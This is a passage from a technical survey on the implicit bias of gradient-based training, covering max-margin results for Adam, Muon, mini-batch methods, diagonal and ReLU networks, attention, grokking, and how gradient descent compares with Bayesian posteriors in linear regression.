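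In experiments on eight synthetic data sets, with ε as small as 10⁻¹¹, the updates eventually differed from the gradient direction by only about 6%. At that point, 83% of the gap in L2 margin between the L∞ and L2 maximum-margin solutions remained. So for a run of realistic length with a tiny ε, full-batch Adam is better described as maximizing the L∞ margin, even though it maximizes the L2 margin in the limit. The later drift towards the L2 solution can make predictions on new data better or worse, depending on the data set.

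#### Muon and the spectral margin

Muon, a newer optimiser for large language models, treats a layer's weights as a matrix. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches vectors in different directions, and the largest is its spectral norm. In its ideal form, Muon sets every non-zero singular value of the gradient to 1 before taking a step. This is steepest descent for the spectral norm, or spectral descent. In the experiments of *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025), spectral descent favoured the spectral-norm margin over other margins.

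Exact singular values take a lot of computation, so Muon in practice approximates the operation by applying a polynomial five times, and it adds a small ε to a divisor. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) prove in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that these two modifications together change which solution Muon converges to. When the gradient is tiny compared with ε, the polynomial is almost linear, so the update is close to a multiple of the plain gradient. Like gradient descent, Muon then converges to the solution with the largest margin in the Frobenius norm, which is the L2 norm of the matrix entries.

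The example has one training input, the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. The max-margin solution under the Frobenius norm has diagonal entries in the ratio 2 to 1, and the one under the spectral norm has equal entries. With ε set to zero and five applications of Muon's usual polynomial, the ratio lies between 5/9 and 3/4, so the smaller input entry gets the larger weight, and the result matches neither max-margin solution. With a positive ε, the ratio tends to 2, as in the Frobenius solution.

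The theorem's conditions are restrictive. For the logistic loss, with Muon's default ε of 10⁻⁷ and inputs of norm one, it requires a step size below about 10⁻⁹. The version for the exponential loss permits far larger steps. Wu and colleagues also show how to keep the spectral limit by using a different polynomial and applying it more times per step as training proceeds. By the millionth step, their schedule applies it 69 times instead of five.

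### What mini-batches change

Plain stochastic gradient descent computes each gradient from only a few examples, called a mini-batch, but still converges to the same L2 max-margin direction as full-batch gradient descent if the steps are small enough. This holds with or without momentum (averaging over recent gradients). *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) reviews the earlier proofs of these results.

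Methods that rescale each gradient are more fragile. Li and colleagues construct a case in which sign descent, the L∞ method, never learns to classify two separable points correctly. In one version, the points are (1, −½) and (−½, 1) after each is multiplied by its label. The direction (1, 1) gives both a positive score. But sign descent on one example at a time uses only the signs (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so if its weights start at zero, they always have the form (c, −c). The two scores are then 1.5c and −1.5c, which can't both be positive. This failure doesn't occur when both examples are in the batch.

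Momentum helps because it averages the gradients of different batches before the rescaling. With m batches per pass through the data, Li and colleagues prove that the margin falls short of the maximum by at most 2(1 − β)m(m² − 1)R, where β is the momentum parameter and R bounds the size of the inputs. This bound is pessimistic. For their experiment with 200 examples, batches of 20 and β = 0.99, it allows a shortfall of 19.8R, although the maximum margin is at most 2R. The L2 version of the method still converged to the max-margin solution. They also prove that variance reduction, which corrects each mini-batch gradient with a full gradient computed once per pass, makes the method converge to exactly the same solution as full-batch training for any batch size, though the rate they guarantee is slower.

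With one example per step and neither of these corrections, the algorithm can converge to a direction other than the max-margin one. Li and colleagues analyse data in which examples of different classes lie along different axes, and the two-point data set above is equivalent to one such data set. If the algorithm rescales every single-example gradient to length one, it adds (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the weight vector equally often, so the vector's direction tends to 45 degrees instead of 26.6. The new point (−1, 1.5) keeps the label plus. Including the first point three times would change the limiting direction to 18 degrees, whereas duplicates don't affect a max-margin classifier.

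The classifier that Adam converges to can also depend on the batch size. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs data sets on which Adam, used with one example per step, converges to the L2 max-margin classifier instead of the L∞ one. On general data, an approximation to this algorithm maximises the margin in a norm that depends on the data. The paper also proves that Signum, which is sign descent with momentum, reaches the L∞ solution for any batch size, although Li and colleagues point out that the proof assumes training cycles through the same fixed batches in the same order.

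### What large steps change

Soudry's theorem requires a small step size, but later work has removed this condition for logistic regression. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) summarises results showing that, on separable data, gradient descent converges to the max-margin direction for every constant step size, even when the loss at first goes up and down, and that larger steps speed up convergence. When the classes overlap, large steps can instead make the weights cycle. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) proves that a simple schedule of increasing step sizes makes the loss fall exponentially without an initial unstable phase.

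The two-point example helps to explain why the speed of convergence can change without changing the limiting direction. Eliminating t from the solution gives the curve w₂ = ½ ln(4e^(w₁) − 3). In the limit of small steps, the step-size schedule affects only how fast the weights travel along this curve. Plain gradient flow slows down because the gradient shrinks with the loss. At constant speed one along the same curve, the label of (−1, 1.5) would flip at about time 5 instead of 61, and the direction would come within one degree of its limit at about time 36 instead of 50 trillion.

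Normalised gradient descent divides the gradient by its length. Fan and Szepesvári cite earlier proofs that it reduces the margin gap at the rate 1/t instead of 1/log t. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) constructs a transformer, the type of network behind language models, in which each layer performs one such step on the labelled examples in its input. With more layers, its output approaches the max-margin direction for those examples. For the same data and loss, the max-margin solution can therefore be a good or poor approximation to the trained classifier, depending on the step sizes.

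### One rule or a family of rules?

Saying that an optimiser maximises its own margin rules out no separating classifier if the norm can be chosen after the fact, because every separating direction is the unique max-margin direction for some norm. Let u be any direction that separates the data, and let zⱼ be the example with the smallest score under u. Some ellipsoid centred on the origin touches the plane of vectors v with v·zⱼ = u·zⱼ only at u. This ellipsoid is the unit ball of a norm. Every other vector v in the ball has v·zⱼ < u·zⱼ, so its smallest score is below that of u, and u is the unique max-margin direction for this norm.

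The claim that an algorithm finds a max-margin solution is a real prediction when the algorithm fixes the norm before anyone sees the data. Full-batch gradient descent with an exponential-tailed loss, coordinate descent with small steps, Adam without ε and ideal Muon all do this. Each norm gives its own max-margin rule, and these rules can classify the same new input differently, as the example with z = (1, 2) shows. For per-sample Adam, the claim is close to empty because the norm depends on the training set.

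The results on ε show that full-batch Adam and the practical version of Muon both end at the L2 solution, but they may take a very long time to reach it. For Adam, the intermediate solution can persist through any run of ordinary length, so the L2 solution isn't the only member of the family that matters in practice. As in regression, the L2 norm also depends on the units of the features, so someone who rescales a feature before training is also choosing a different member of the family.

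## What carries over to deep networks

For a linear model, rescaling a feature changes which solution gradient descent selects. Adding layers has a similar effect, except that the scaling factors are themselves weights and change during training. This is clearest in linear networks, where each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, with nothing nonlinear in between. Such a network computes only linear functions, however many layers it has, so the extra layers change only the path gradient descent takes through those functions.

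### Diagonal linear networks

In a diagonal linear network, each input feature has its own chain of weights. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, study a version in which feature i has the coefficient

βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²

All the uᵢ and vᵢ start at the same value α > 0, so every coefficient starts at zero, whatever α is.

Let gᵢ be the derivative of the squared loss with respect to βᵢ. Under gradient flow, the chain rule gives duᵢ/dt = −2gᵢuᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = 2gᵢvᵢ. Hence uᵢ = α exp(sᵢ) and vᵢ = α exp(−sᵢ), where sᵢ is −2 times the integral of gᵢ over time, and

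βᵢ = 2α² sinh(2sᵢ)

The vector s is a sum of gradients, so it lies in the row space of the data. In linear regression the weights themselves lie there. Here it is arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²) that does, and this is the first-order condition for minimising

Q(β) = α² Σ q(βᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2)

among all β that fit the data. Since Q is convex, the condition is also sufficient. Woodworth and colleagues thus obtain an exact description of the solution for every α, provided that training reaches a perfect fit.

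Near zero, q(z) is about z²/4. If α is large, every βᵢ/α² is small, so gradient flow approximately minimises the L2 norm. For large z, q(z) grows like |z| log |z|, which is roughly proportional to |z| over the relevant range. A small α therefore leads to the solution with the least L1 norm, which usually has many coefficients equal to zero.

The training input (1, 2) with label 5 shows the transition. The last column gives the prediction at the new input (2, −1).

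| Starting value α | Coefficients reached | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 0.00 |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | −0.19 |
| 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) | −2.11 |
| 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) | −2.46 |
| limit 0 | (0, 2.5) | −2.5 |

The data, the loss and the initial function are the same in every row. A large α gives the kernel regime, in which the weights need only a small relative change to fit the data, so the network stays close to its linearisation, as very wide networks can. A small α gives the rich regime, in which the weights have to grow by a large factor. This growth is exponential, so the weights on the feature with the steeper gradient end up much larger than the others.

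Woodworth and colleagues show that a moderately large α is enough to approximate the least-L2-norm solution, but approximating the least-L1-norm solution can take an exponentially small α. If the training input is (1, 1.1) instead of (1, 2), the least-L1 solution puts all the weight on the second feature. At α = 0.01, the first coefficient is still 39% of the second, and reducing it to 1% takes an α of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Experiments that start from small weights may therefore be far from the limit that the theory describes.

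Whether the least-L1 or the least-L2 solution predicts better depends on the function that generated the data. When only r of d features matter and the inputs are Gaussian, the least-L1 solution predicts well from roughly r log d examples, whereas the least-L2 solution needs a number proportional to d.

Depth alone does not make gradient descent favor a small L1 norm. Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020), in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, prove that a fully connected linear network approaches the least-L2 solution as its starting weights shrink to zero, whereas a diagonal network approaches the least-L1 solution. The first matrix of a fully connected network can absorb any rotation of the inputs, so the solution does not depend on the choice of feature axes, as it does in a diagonal network.

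In classification with an exponential-tailed loss, the weights grow without limit and should eventually become much larger than any starting values. Yun and colleagues prove that a diagonal network with k layers then converges to a stationary point of a margin problem that uses the L(2/k) norm, which is the L1 norm for two layers. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) relates this result to the kernel regime, where large starting weights lead to the L2 solution. Which result applies depends on how far training goes relative to the starting scale. As Vardi explains in the 2022 survey, a run that stops at a fixed loss, such as 10⁻¹⁰, still ends near the L2 solution if its starting weights were large enough.

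### Matrix factorisation

In matrix completion, a model is trained on some entries of a matrix and predicts the others. A two-layer linear network represents the matrix as a product W = W₂W₁. Even when the factors' dimensions are large enough to produce any matrix, gradient descent from small initial weights tends to find a W of low rank, meaning one with few nonzero singular values. This often recovers the missing entries if the true matrix has low rank.

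In 2017, researchers proposed an explanation for the tendency. They conjectured that gradient descent, from a small enough start, finds the completion with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). That would be the matrix counterpart of the L1 result. Yun and colleagues cite proofs for a special case, in which the matrices that define the measurements commute and each factor starts as a small multiple of the identity. In later experiments, deeper factorisations recovered low-rank matrices more accurately, which led to a rival conjecture that no norm could explain the results in general.

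*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) uses a 2 × 2 matrix to show that a preference for low norm can conflict with a preference for low rank. The matrix has top row (w, 1) and bottom row (1, 0), and w is its only missing entry. The nuclear norm and the other common matrix norms are smallest at w = 0, and minimising any norm keeps w within a bounded range. The determinant is −1 for every w, so no completion has rank 1. But as w grows, one singular value grows and the other shrinks, and the matrix comes arbitrarily close to rank 1.

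Gradient flow moves W towards low rank rather than low norm. Razin and Cohen assume that the two factors start balanced (W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ), which means the determinant of W never changes sign. Under common random initialisations, it starts positive half the time. Let b be the current value of the bottom-right entry, which training pushes towards 0 while it pushes the two off-diagonal entries towards 1. If the determinant is positive, w·b exceeds the product of the off-diagonal entries, so |w| must exceed roughly 1/|b|. In that case, |w| is at least 98 when the loss (half the sum of squared errors) reaches 0.00005. As the loss goes to zero, |w| and every norm of W go to infinity.

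The effect does not require the bottom-right entry to be exactly zero. If the entry is 0.01, the smallest nuclear norm is 2, at w = 0.01. A completion of rank exactly 1 now exists too, at w = 100, with a nuclear norm of about 100. Gradient flow that starts with a positive determinant and fits the data can only end at w = 100 or above.

Razin and Cohen's theorem does not cover the other half of the starting points, and their proof that the loss reaches zero applies only to a two-layer factorisation that starts at a multiple of the identity. In their experiments, the loss reached zero more generally. They suggest that rank describes the preference better than any norm does, and they found a similar preference when they factorised tensors, which corresponds to a kind of nonlinear network. These results do not show whether gradient descent causes the preference or most factorisations that fit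 the data have low rank anyway. Random sampling can test this.

### Homogeneous networks

A ReLU network without bias terms is not linear in its input, but it is homogeneous in its parameters θ, meaning that multiplying them all by c > 0 multiplies the output by cᵏ, where k is the number of layers. The predicted labels therefore depend only on the direction of θ, as they do for a linear classifier. The score of example i is qᵢ = yᵢf(xᵢ; θ), and the normalised margin is the smallest qᵢ divided by ‖θ‖ᵏ.

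Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, assume that the loss has an exponential tail and that gradient flow at some point classifies every training example correctly by some margin. For the exponential loss, summed over the examples, this means a loss below 1. They don't prove that training reaches this point, but they show that once it does, the loss goes to zero, the parameters grow without limit, and a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases.

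For the exponential loss L, the smoothed margin is log(1/L)/‖θ‖ᵏ. With n examples, log(1/L) differs from the smallest score by at most log n, and this difference divided by ‖θ‖ᵏ becomes negligible as ‖θ‖ grows.

The proof that it never decreases is short. Let v = −θ·∇L. Homogeneity implies θ·∇qᵢ = kqᵢ, and no qᵢ is smaller than log(1/L), so

v = k Σ qᵢ exp(−qᵢ) ≥ k L log(1/L)

The length of θ grows according to d(log ‖θ‖)/dt = v/‖θ‖². Meanwhile,

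d(log log(1/L))/dt = ‖∇L‖² / (L log(1/L)) ≥ v² / (‖θ‖² L log(1/L)) ≥ kv/‖θ‖²

The numerator of the smoothed margin therefore grows, in relative terms, at least as fast as the denominator. The first inequality is strict unless the gradient points along θ, so the smoothed margin increases whenever θ is changing direction.

Lyu and Li also show that any direction the parameters keep returning to satisfies the first-order conditions of a margin problem. Whether they settle on one direction is a subtle question, since Lyu and Li construct a smooth homogeneous function on which gradient flow circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky proved in 2020 that ReLU networks do settle. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, combine the two results: the direction of θ converges to that of a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the problem

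minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every i

At a KKT point, θ is a weighted sum of the gradients of the qᵢ. The weights are non-negative, and the weight is zero for every example whose score exceeds 1.

Margins grow slowly in practice, as they do in the linear case. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST for 10,000 epochs with a constant step size, and the normalised margin reached only about 0.00018. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached 0.0012 and the training loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰.

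### KKT points without the largest margin

For a linear classifier, any weights that satisfy the KKT conditions give the largest margin, because the constraints are linear in the weights. A network's constraints are nonlinear, so its weights can satisfy the conditions without maximizing the margin, just as a gradient can be zero at a saddle point instead of a minimum.

The simplest failure occurs in a two-layer diagonal network trained on one example, with input (1, 2) and label +1. The network's output is a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂. Vardi and colleagues start both layers at (1, 0). The gradient for a₂ is proportional to b₂ and vice versa, so both start at zero and stay there. Training converges in direction to a = b = (1, 0), which has squared norm 2. Using only the second feature, with a₂ = b₂ = 1/√2, gives the same output with squared norm 1. Even a slight shift of weight towards the second feature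 lowers the norm for the same output, so the limit is not even a local optimum.

That example needs two weights to start at exactly zero, which a random start avoids. Vardi and colleagues' second example has no such weakness. The network has two hidden ReLU units:

f(x) = v₁ max(0, w₁·x) + v₂ max(0, w₂·x)

The training inputs are (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label +1. Suppose the first unit starts active on both inputs, with v₁ > 0, and the second starts active on neither. The second unit receives no gradient and never changes, while the first grows without limit. In the limiting direction, scaled so that both scores equal 1, the first unit has w₁ = (0, 2) and v₁ = 2, the second is zero, and the squared norm is 8. If each unit were active on a different input instead, a squared norm of 3.9 would be enough to give the same scores, and the normalised margin would be more than twice as large.

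The limit is not even a local optimum, because tilting w₁ slightly towards the first input and using the second unit to make up the shortfall on the other input lowers the norm. If the starting directions of w₁ and w₂ and the signs of v₁ and v₂ are chosen uniformly at random, at least 0.6% of starts lead to this outcome. The problem persists under small changes to the inputs, and the ratio between the two norms grows without bound as the two inputs approach opposite directions.

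Vardi and colleagues prove that fully connected linear networks of any depth do reach a global optimum. They prove the same for two-layer linear networks without shared weights, provided that no hidden unit has vanished in the limit. For two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights, the limit is at least a local optimum if every hidden unit receives a non-zero input from every training example. With three or more layers, this condition doesn't guarantee even a local optimum.

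Most of these counterexamples rely on a specially chosen starting point, and except in the two-unit ReLU case, Vardi and colleagues do not estimate how often random starts would fail in the same way. Lyu and Li's theorem thus shows that training moves toward a larger margin and that the endpoint satisfies a necessary condition for maximum margin. Unlike Soudry's theorem for linear classifiers, it doesn't identify the endpoint.

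### Infinitely many hidden units

The two-unit network fails because neither unit points in a direction from which training can improve the fit. With enough units in enough directions, at least one always does. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chizat and Bach, 2020) studies a network that averages the outputs of infinitely many hidden units. The network's state is therefore a probability distribution over the parameters of a single unit, and training moves this distribution. If training converges, it converges to a global optimum of a margin problem.

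The length in that problem is the variation norm of the function. This is the smallest possible sum of weights when the function is written as a weighted sum of hidden units with parameter vectors of length one. It is an L1 norm over hidden units, and it favours functions that a few kinds of unit can produce. It is closely related to the integral of |g″| that favoured the tent over the spline in the earlier one-dimensional example. If training changes only the output weights, the solution is instead the max-margin classifier for a kernel, with an L2-type norm.

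The difference between the norms matters when the label depends on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input. Chizat and Bach prove that in this case adding irrelevant dimensions does not shrink the variation-norm margin, and they derive error bounds that do not depend on the dimension, whereas the kernel classifier has no such guarantee.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The starting distribution covers every direction in parameter space.
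- The hidden units can fit any labelling of the training inputs.
- A unit's output varies smoothly with its parameters and scales with the square of their length. This admits squared ReLU units but excludes ordinary ones.
- The distribution of directions converges, and so do the relative weights that the loss gives to the examples. Chizat and Bach assume this and leave its proof open.

The theorem does not estimate how many units or how much training time a finite network would need. In Chizat and Bach's experiments, finite networks with ordinary ReLU units behaved much as the theorem predicts.

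### ReLU networks with the squared loss

With the squared loss, the parameters usually stop at a finite point, so the starting point still matters. For ReLU networks that move far from their linearisation, there is no general rule. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* cites a 2021 counterexample by Vardi and Shamir, with one ReLU unit and three training examples, showing that the limit cannot in general be described as the minimiser of some function of the weights. Even in the worst case, though, if training reaches a global minimum, the parameters travel at most twice the distance from the starting point to the nearest one.

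More precise results are possible when the training inputs are orthogonal to each other, because one example's gradient then doesn't affect the fit to another. Random inputs in very high dimensions are nearly orthogonal. For such inputs, *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* finds that gradient descent on networks with one or two ReLU units ends near the least-norm solution but generally not at it. For one unit, the distance between the two solutions is of order √(n₋/s), where n₋ is the number of examples with negative labels and s is the average squared length of an input.

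Two orthogonal inputs of length one, (1, 0) with label 1 and (0, 1) with label −1, show where the gap comes from. A single ReLU unit cannot output a negative number, so its best output on the second input is 0. If the weights start just above zero, the unit is active on both inputs, and the first gradient step, with step size 0.5, takes the weights to about (0.5, −0.5). The unit is then inactive on the second input, so the second weight gets no further gradient and training ends at (1, −0.5). The least-norm solution is (1, 0). At the new input (1, −1), the trained unit predicts 1.5 and the least-norm solution predicts 1.

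The error, of order √(n₋/s), shrinks as s grows, but the least-norm solution shrinks at the same rate. Its length is of order √(n₊/s), where n₊ is the number of positive labels. When the positive and negative labels are similar in number and size, the error therefore stays a roughly constant fraction of the solution's length, however high the dimension. If all the labels are positive, the single unit reaches the least-norm solution exactly.

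The theorem also requires that every example activate the unit at initialization and that the effective dimension be at least a constant times n², where n is the number of examples. For 1,000 examples, that means a million or more. In simulations with random initialization, a positive example that began inactive stayed inactive, and training got stuck in a local minimum.

For networks with more units, the number of units decides whether gradient flow finds the least norm. Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, study two-layer networks whose starting weights shrink towards zero. They build on three earlier results for orthogonal inputs:

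- A width of order log n is enough to fit n examples with high probability.
- Gradient flow reaches the least norm if some unit starts active on all the positive examples and another on all the negative ones, which takes a width of about 2ⁿ.
- Below that width, it misses the least norm with high probability.

Town and colleagues describe what happens between these widths. Training plateaus until one hidden unit suddenly grows and fits all the remaining examples that activate it and have labels matching its sign. These are about half of the remaining examples with that sign. The cycle then repeats with another unit, and after roughly log n such jumps the network fits every example.

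Fitting the examples in several groups gives a larger norm than fitting them all with one unit. For labels of size 1, a unit that fits g examples adds √g to half the squared norm. With 32 positive examples, a single unit would add 5.7, but a random unit has about one chance in 8.6 billion of starting active on all of them with the right sign. Groups of 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 add 12.2, about twice as much. Town and colleagues prove that for large training sets with labels of equal size, the squared norm is, with high probability, at most five times the minimum. The minimum norm is therefore a fair guide to the solution's norm here, but not to which solution gradient descent finds. Their bound doesn't capture how the norm falls as the network gets wider.

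### Grokking and the choice of norm

In some experiments, a network fits its training data almost perfectly but predicts badly on new data until, much later, its test error suddenly drops. This is called grokking. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (Kur, Rugina and colleagues, 2026) examines when the last small step towards an exact fit can lower test error so much.

Their theorems concern linear regression with an explicit penalty, not gradient descent. The estimator minimises ‖y − Xb‖ plus a multiple of a norm of b. Because the first term is not squared, the solution fits the data exactly whenever that multiple is below some positive threshold.

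Kur and colleagues prove a theorem about noiseless data with far more features than examples and a sparse true model. They construct a family of norms that blend L1 and L∞. In the limit of large data sets, the training error stays at zero as the blend changes, but at a critical value the test error jumps from zero to that of a model that always predicts zero. Two nearly identical norms can therefore select solutions that both fit the training data perfectly but have very different test errors.

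When the numbers of features and examples are comparable, Kur and colleagues measure the ratio of the fall in test error to the fall in training error just before the model fits the data exactly. If the problem is sparse enough and has many more features than examples, this ratio is positive for norms strictly between L1 and L2, and it increases as the norm moves towards L1 or the true model becomes sparser. For the L1 norm itself, the ratio is infinite when there is no noise and the number of examples is at a critical value.

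Label noise reverses the result for L1, so that an approximate fit predicts better than an exact one. For L2, the last step towards an exact fit does harm if there is noise and makes no difference at the margin if there isn't. When the true coefficients are Gaussian instead of sparse, an exact fit predicts worse than an approximate one for every norm from L1 up to but not including L2.

The link to gradient descent is experimental. Kur and colleagues trained diagonal linear networks on 2,000 examples with 10,000 features, and smaller initial weights gave a larger late improvement, as expected from a shift towards the minimum L1 norm. Stopping these networks early gave nearly the same test error as a suitable penalty. In small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, the late improvement shrank as the output scale increased, which is consistent with the same explanation. But nobody has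 shown that those transformers minimise a sparsity-promoting norm, or in which coordinates their solution would be sparse. The theorems also describe only how much a model can gain near an exact fit, not how long it takes to get there, which is the other part of grokking.

### Attention and networks that are not homogeneous

Skip connections, and bias terms beyond the first layer, generally make a ReLU network non-homogeneous. Rescaling its parameters then changes the balance between its parts, and Lyu and Li's theorem no longer applies. Vardi's survey mentions one result suggesting that, for sums of homogeneous networks of different orders, training may favour solutions that discard the lowest-order parts. In Lyu and Li's experiments on MNIST, the normalised margin also kept growing in networks with biases.

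An attention layer, the central component of a transformer, scores each earlier token, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and outputs a weighted average. To copy one token exactly, it has to give that token a weight of 1, which it can only approach as the gaps between that token's score and the others go to infinity. Training with the squared loss can then behave like classification on separable data.

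Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, study this in a task where the model has to find the one earlier token that correlates with the current one and copy the token after it. In a simplified attention model, they observed runs in which the parameters kept growing while their direction approached the max-margin separator between matching and non-matching tokens. They prove that this happens when the training data meet a geometric condition, assuming that the loss goes to zero and the run satisfies several technical conditions. Random data meet the geometric condition with high probability, and when it holds, the loss has no minimum at finite parameter values. The loss function alone doesn't determine which selection rule applies, since the squared loss leads to a maximum-margin direction here and a minimum-norm solution in linear regression.

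### The theorems side by side

| Model | Loss | Algorithm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer diagonal linear network | Squared | Gradient flow, all weights start at α | Global optimum of Q, between least L1 and least L2 norm, if training fits the data (Woodworth and colleagues) |
| Fully connected linear network | Squared | Gradient flow, start shrinking to zero | Global optimum: least L2 norm (Yun and colleagues) |
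| Matrix factorisation | Squared | Gradient flow, balanced start | Counterexample: every norm can go to infinity (Razin and Cohen) |
| Fully connected linear network | Exponential or logistic | Gradient flow, once the loss is low | Global optimum of the margin problem (Vardi and colleagues) |
| Homogeneous ReLU network | Exponential or logistic | Gradient flow, once the loss is low | KKT point of the margin problem (Lyu and Li, with Ji and Telgarsky) |
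| ReLU network with two hidden units | Exponential or logistic | Gradient flow | Counterexample: KKT point that is not a local optimum (Vardi and colleagues) |
| Infinitely wide two-layer network, smooth units | Exponential-tailed | Gradient flow, assumed to converge | Global optimum: largest margin in the variation norm (Chizat and Bach) |
| One or two ReLU units, nearly orthogonal inputs | Squared | Gradient descent, small start, steps of order 1/s | Approximation: near the least norm, with upper and lower bounds on the gap (*How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*) |
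| Two-layer ReLU network, orthogonal inputs, width between log n and 2ⁿ | Squared | Gradient flow, start shrinking to zero | Approximation: squared norm within a constant factor of the least (Town and colleagues) |
| Simplified attention model | Squared | Gradient descent, loss assumed to vanish | Largest-margin direction, under further conditions (Gonon and colleagues) |

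## Posterior weighting over the same solutions

These theorems describe a single solution, or at least narrow down where training ends, whereas a Bayesian posterior spreads its weight over every solution that fits the data. Gradient descent and the posterior can still make the same predictions. Linear models allow an exact comparison, and in the standard regression case the two predictions are identical. In classification the two can predict different labels, though the difference in accuracy is small when the model class contains the truth.

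The zero-noise posterior is the prior restricted to the interpolating solutions. For classification, *Bayes Point Machines* (Herbrich, Graepel and Campbell, 2001) obtains it by assuming that each label is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^β) and letting β go to infinity. In regression, the interpolating solutions usually have prior probability zero, just as a line in a plane has zero area, so the posterior is defined as the limit as the label noise shrinks to zero.

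There are three common ways to predict from a posterior:

- A posterior draw is one parameter setting, sampled at random according to its posterior probability.
- The posterior average is the weighted average of all settings' predictions. For class labels, this amounts to a weighted vote.
- The MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimate is the one setting with the highest posterior density.

Gradient descent returns a single solution, and Bayesian methods can too, as a posterior draw or a MAP estimate. The comparison therefore depends on where that solution lies among all those that fit the data.

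### Regression: identical predictions

Suppose the prior makes every weight an independent standard normal variable, and the labels have no noise. As before, split the weight vector into a part inside the row space of X and a part orthogonal to it. Under this prior the two parts are independent. The data fix the first part at Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, which is the minimum-norm interpolator. They carry no information about the second part, so it keeps its prior distribution. The posterior is therefore Gaussian:

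w | y ~ N(Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, I − P), where P = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X

The posterior mean is the solution that gradient descent reaches from zero. Predictions are linear in the weights, so averaging the predictions of all fitting solutions, weighted by the posterior, gives the same number as predicting with the mean weights. The MAP estimate is also the same vector, because the Gaussian density is highest at the shortest vector that fits.

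For the single training input (1, 2) with label 5, gradient descent and the posterior average both predict 0 at (2, −1). The posterior also gives each prediction a variance, which equals the squared distance from the new input to the row space. This variance is 0 at the training input, 0.8 at (1, 0), and 5 at (2, −1), which is orthogonal to the training input and has squared length 5.

This variance doesn't depend on the label. It would still be 5 if the label were 500, even though such a label suggests weights far larger than the prior makes likely. Changing the prior variance from 1 to γ² leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies every predictive variance by γ². Gradient descent's prediction therefore matches the posterior mean for every γ, and the modeller has to set the scale of the uncertainty separately.

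### Random starts as posterior draws

Gradient descent can also reproduce the spread of the posterior if its starting point is random. The formula for its limit from w₀ rearranges to

w∞ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y + (I − P)w₀

If w₀ is drawn from the standard normal prior, w∞ is Gaussian with mean Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y and covariance (I − P)(I − P)ᵀ, which equals I − P because P is a projection. This distribution is the posterior, so each run ends at an exact posterior draw. Matthews, Hron, Turner and Ghahramani described this method, called sample-then-optimise, in a 2017 paper for the workshop *Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference*. *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) uses such runs to estimate how probable the data are under a model.

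The earlier run from (3, 0), which ended at (3.4, 0.8) and predicted 6 at (2, −1), would be an unusual posterior draw, about 2.7 standard deviations from the mean. Random starts are useful for measuring the uncertainty, but a single run from zero gives the mean prediction exactly, while averaging 100 random runs would still leave a standard error of 0.22.

Noisy labels require a change to the objective. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) derives an objective that adds random noise to the labels and penalises distance from the prior draw, so that its minimiser is a draw from the posterior under the noise model. *Thompson Sampling in Function Spaces via Neural Operators* (2025) applies the same idea to a network that trains only its last layer. Because the earlier layers supply fixed features, the model is linear in the weights being trained, and their usual random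 initialisation serves as the prior.

*how to think about overparameterized models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends this view to neural networks, treating trained parameters as a sample from the prior restricted to perfect fits. Its example fits a line to 100 noisy points whose true slope is 1. Ordinary least squares gives a slope of 1.010. The post then adds one parameter per point to absorb the noise, draws all starting values from a standard normal distribution and trains to a perfect fit, which gives a slope of 1.046. The enlarged model is still linear, so the theorem applies and 1.046 is a posterior draw for the slope. For networks, the post relies on the observation that very large models' parameters change little during training. One commenter objected that gradient descent can follow strongly curved paths and may not end at the fitting solution nearest its start.

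#### What the equivalence requires

The theorem depends on the shape of the prior. Gradient descent does not change the part of w₀ orthogonal to the row space, so that part keeps its initial distribution. A posterior conditions that distribution on the row-space part, whose value the data fix. The two distributions are the same when the parts are independent, as they are for a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction.

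A Laplace prior, with density proportional to exp(−|w₁| − |w₂|), breaks this independence. For the same single observation, the predictions at (2, −1) are now:

| Method | Prediction, or its mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from zero | 0 | none |
| Gradient descent from random Laplace starts | 0 | 10 |
| Zero-noise posterior | 0.16 | 16.6 |
| MAP estimate | −2.5 | none |

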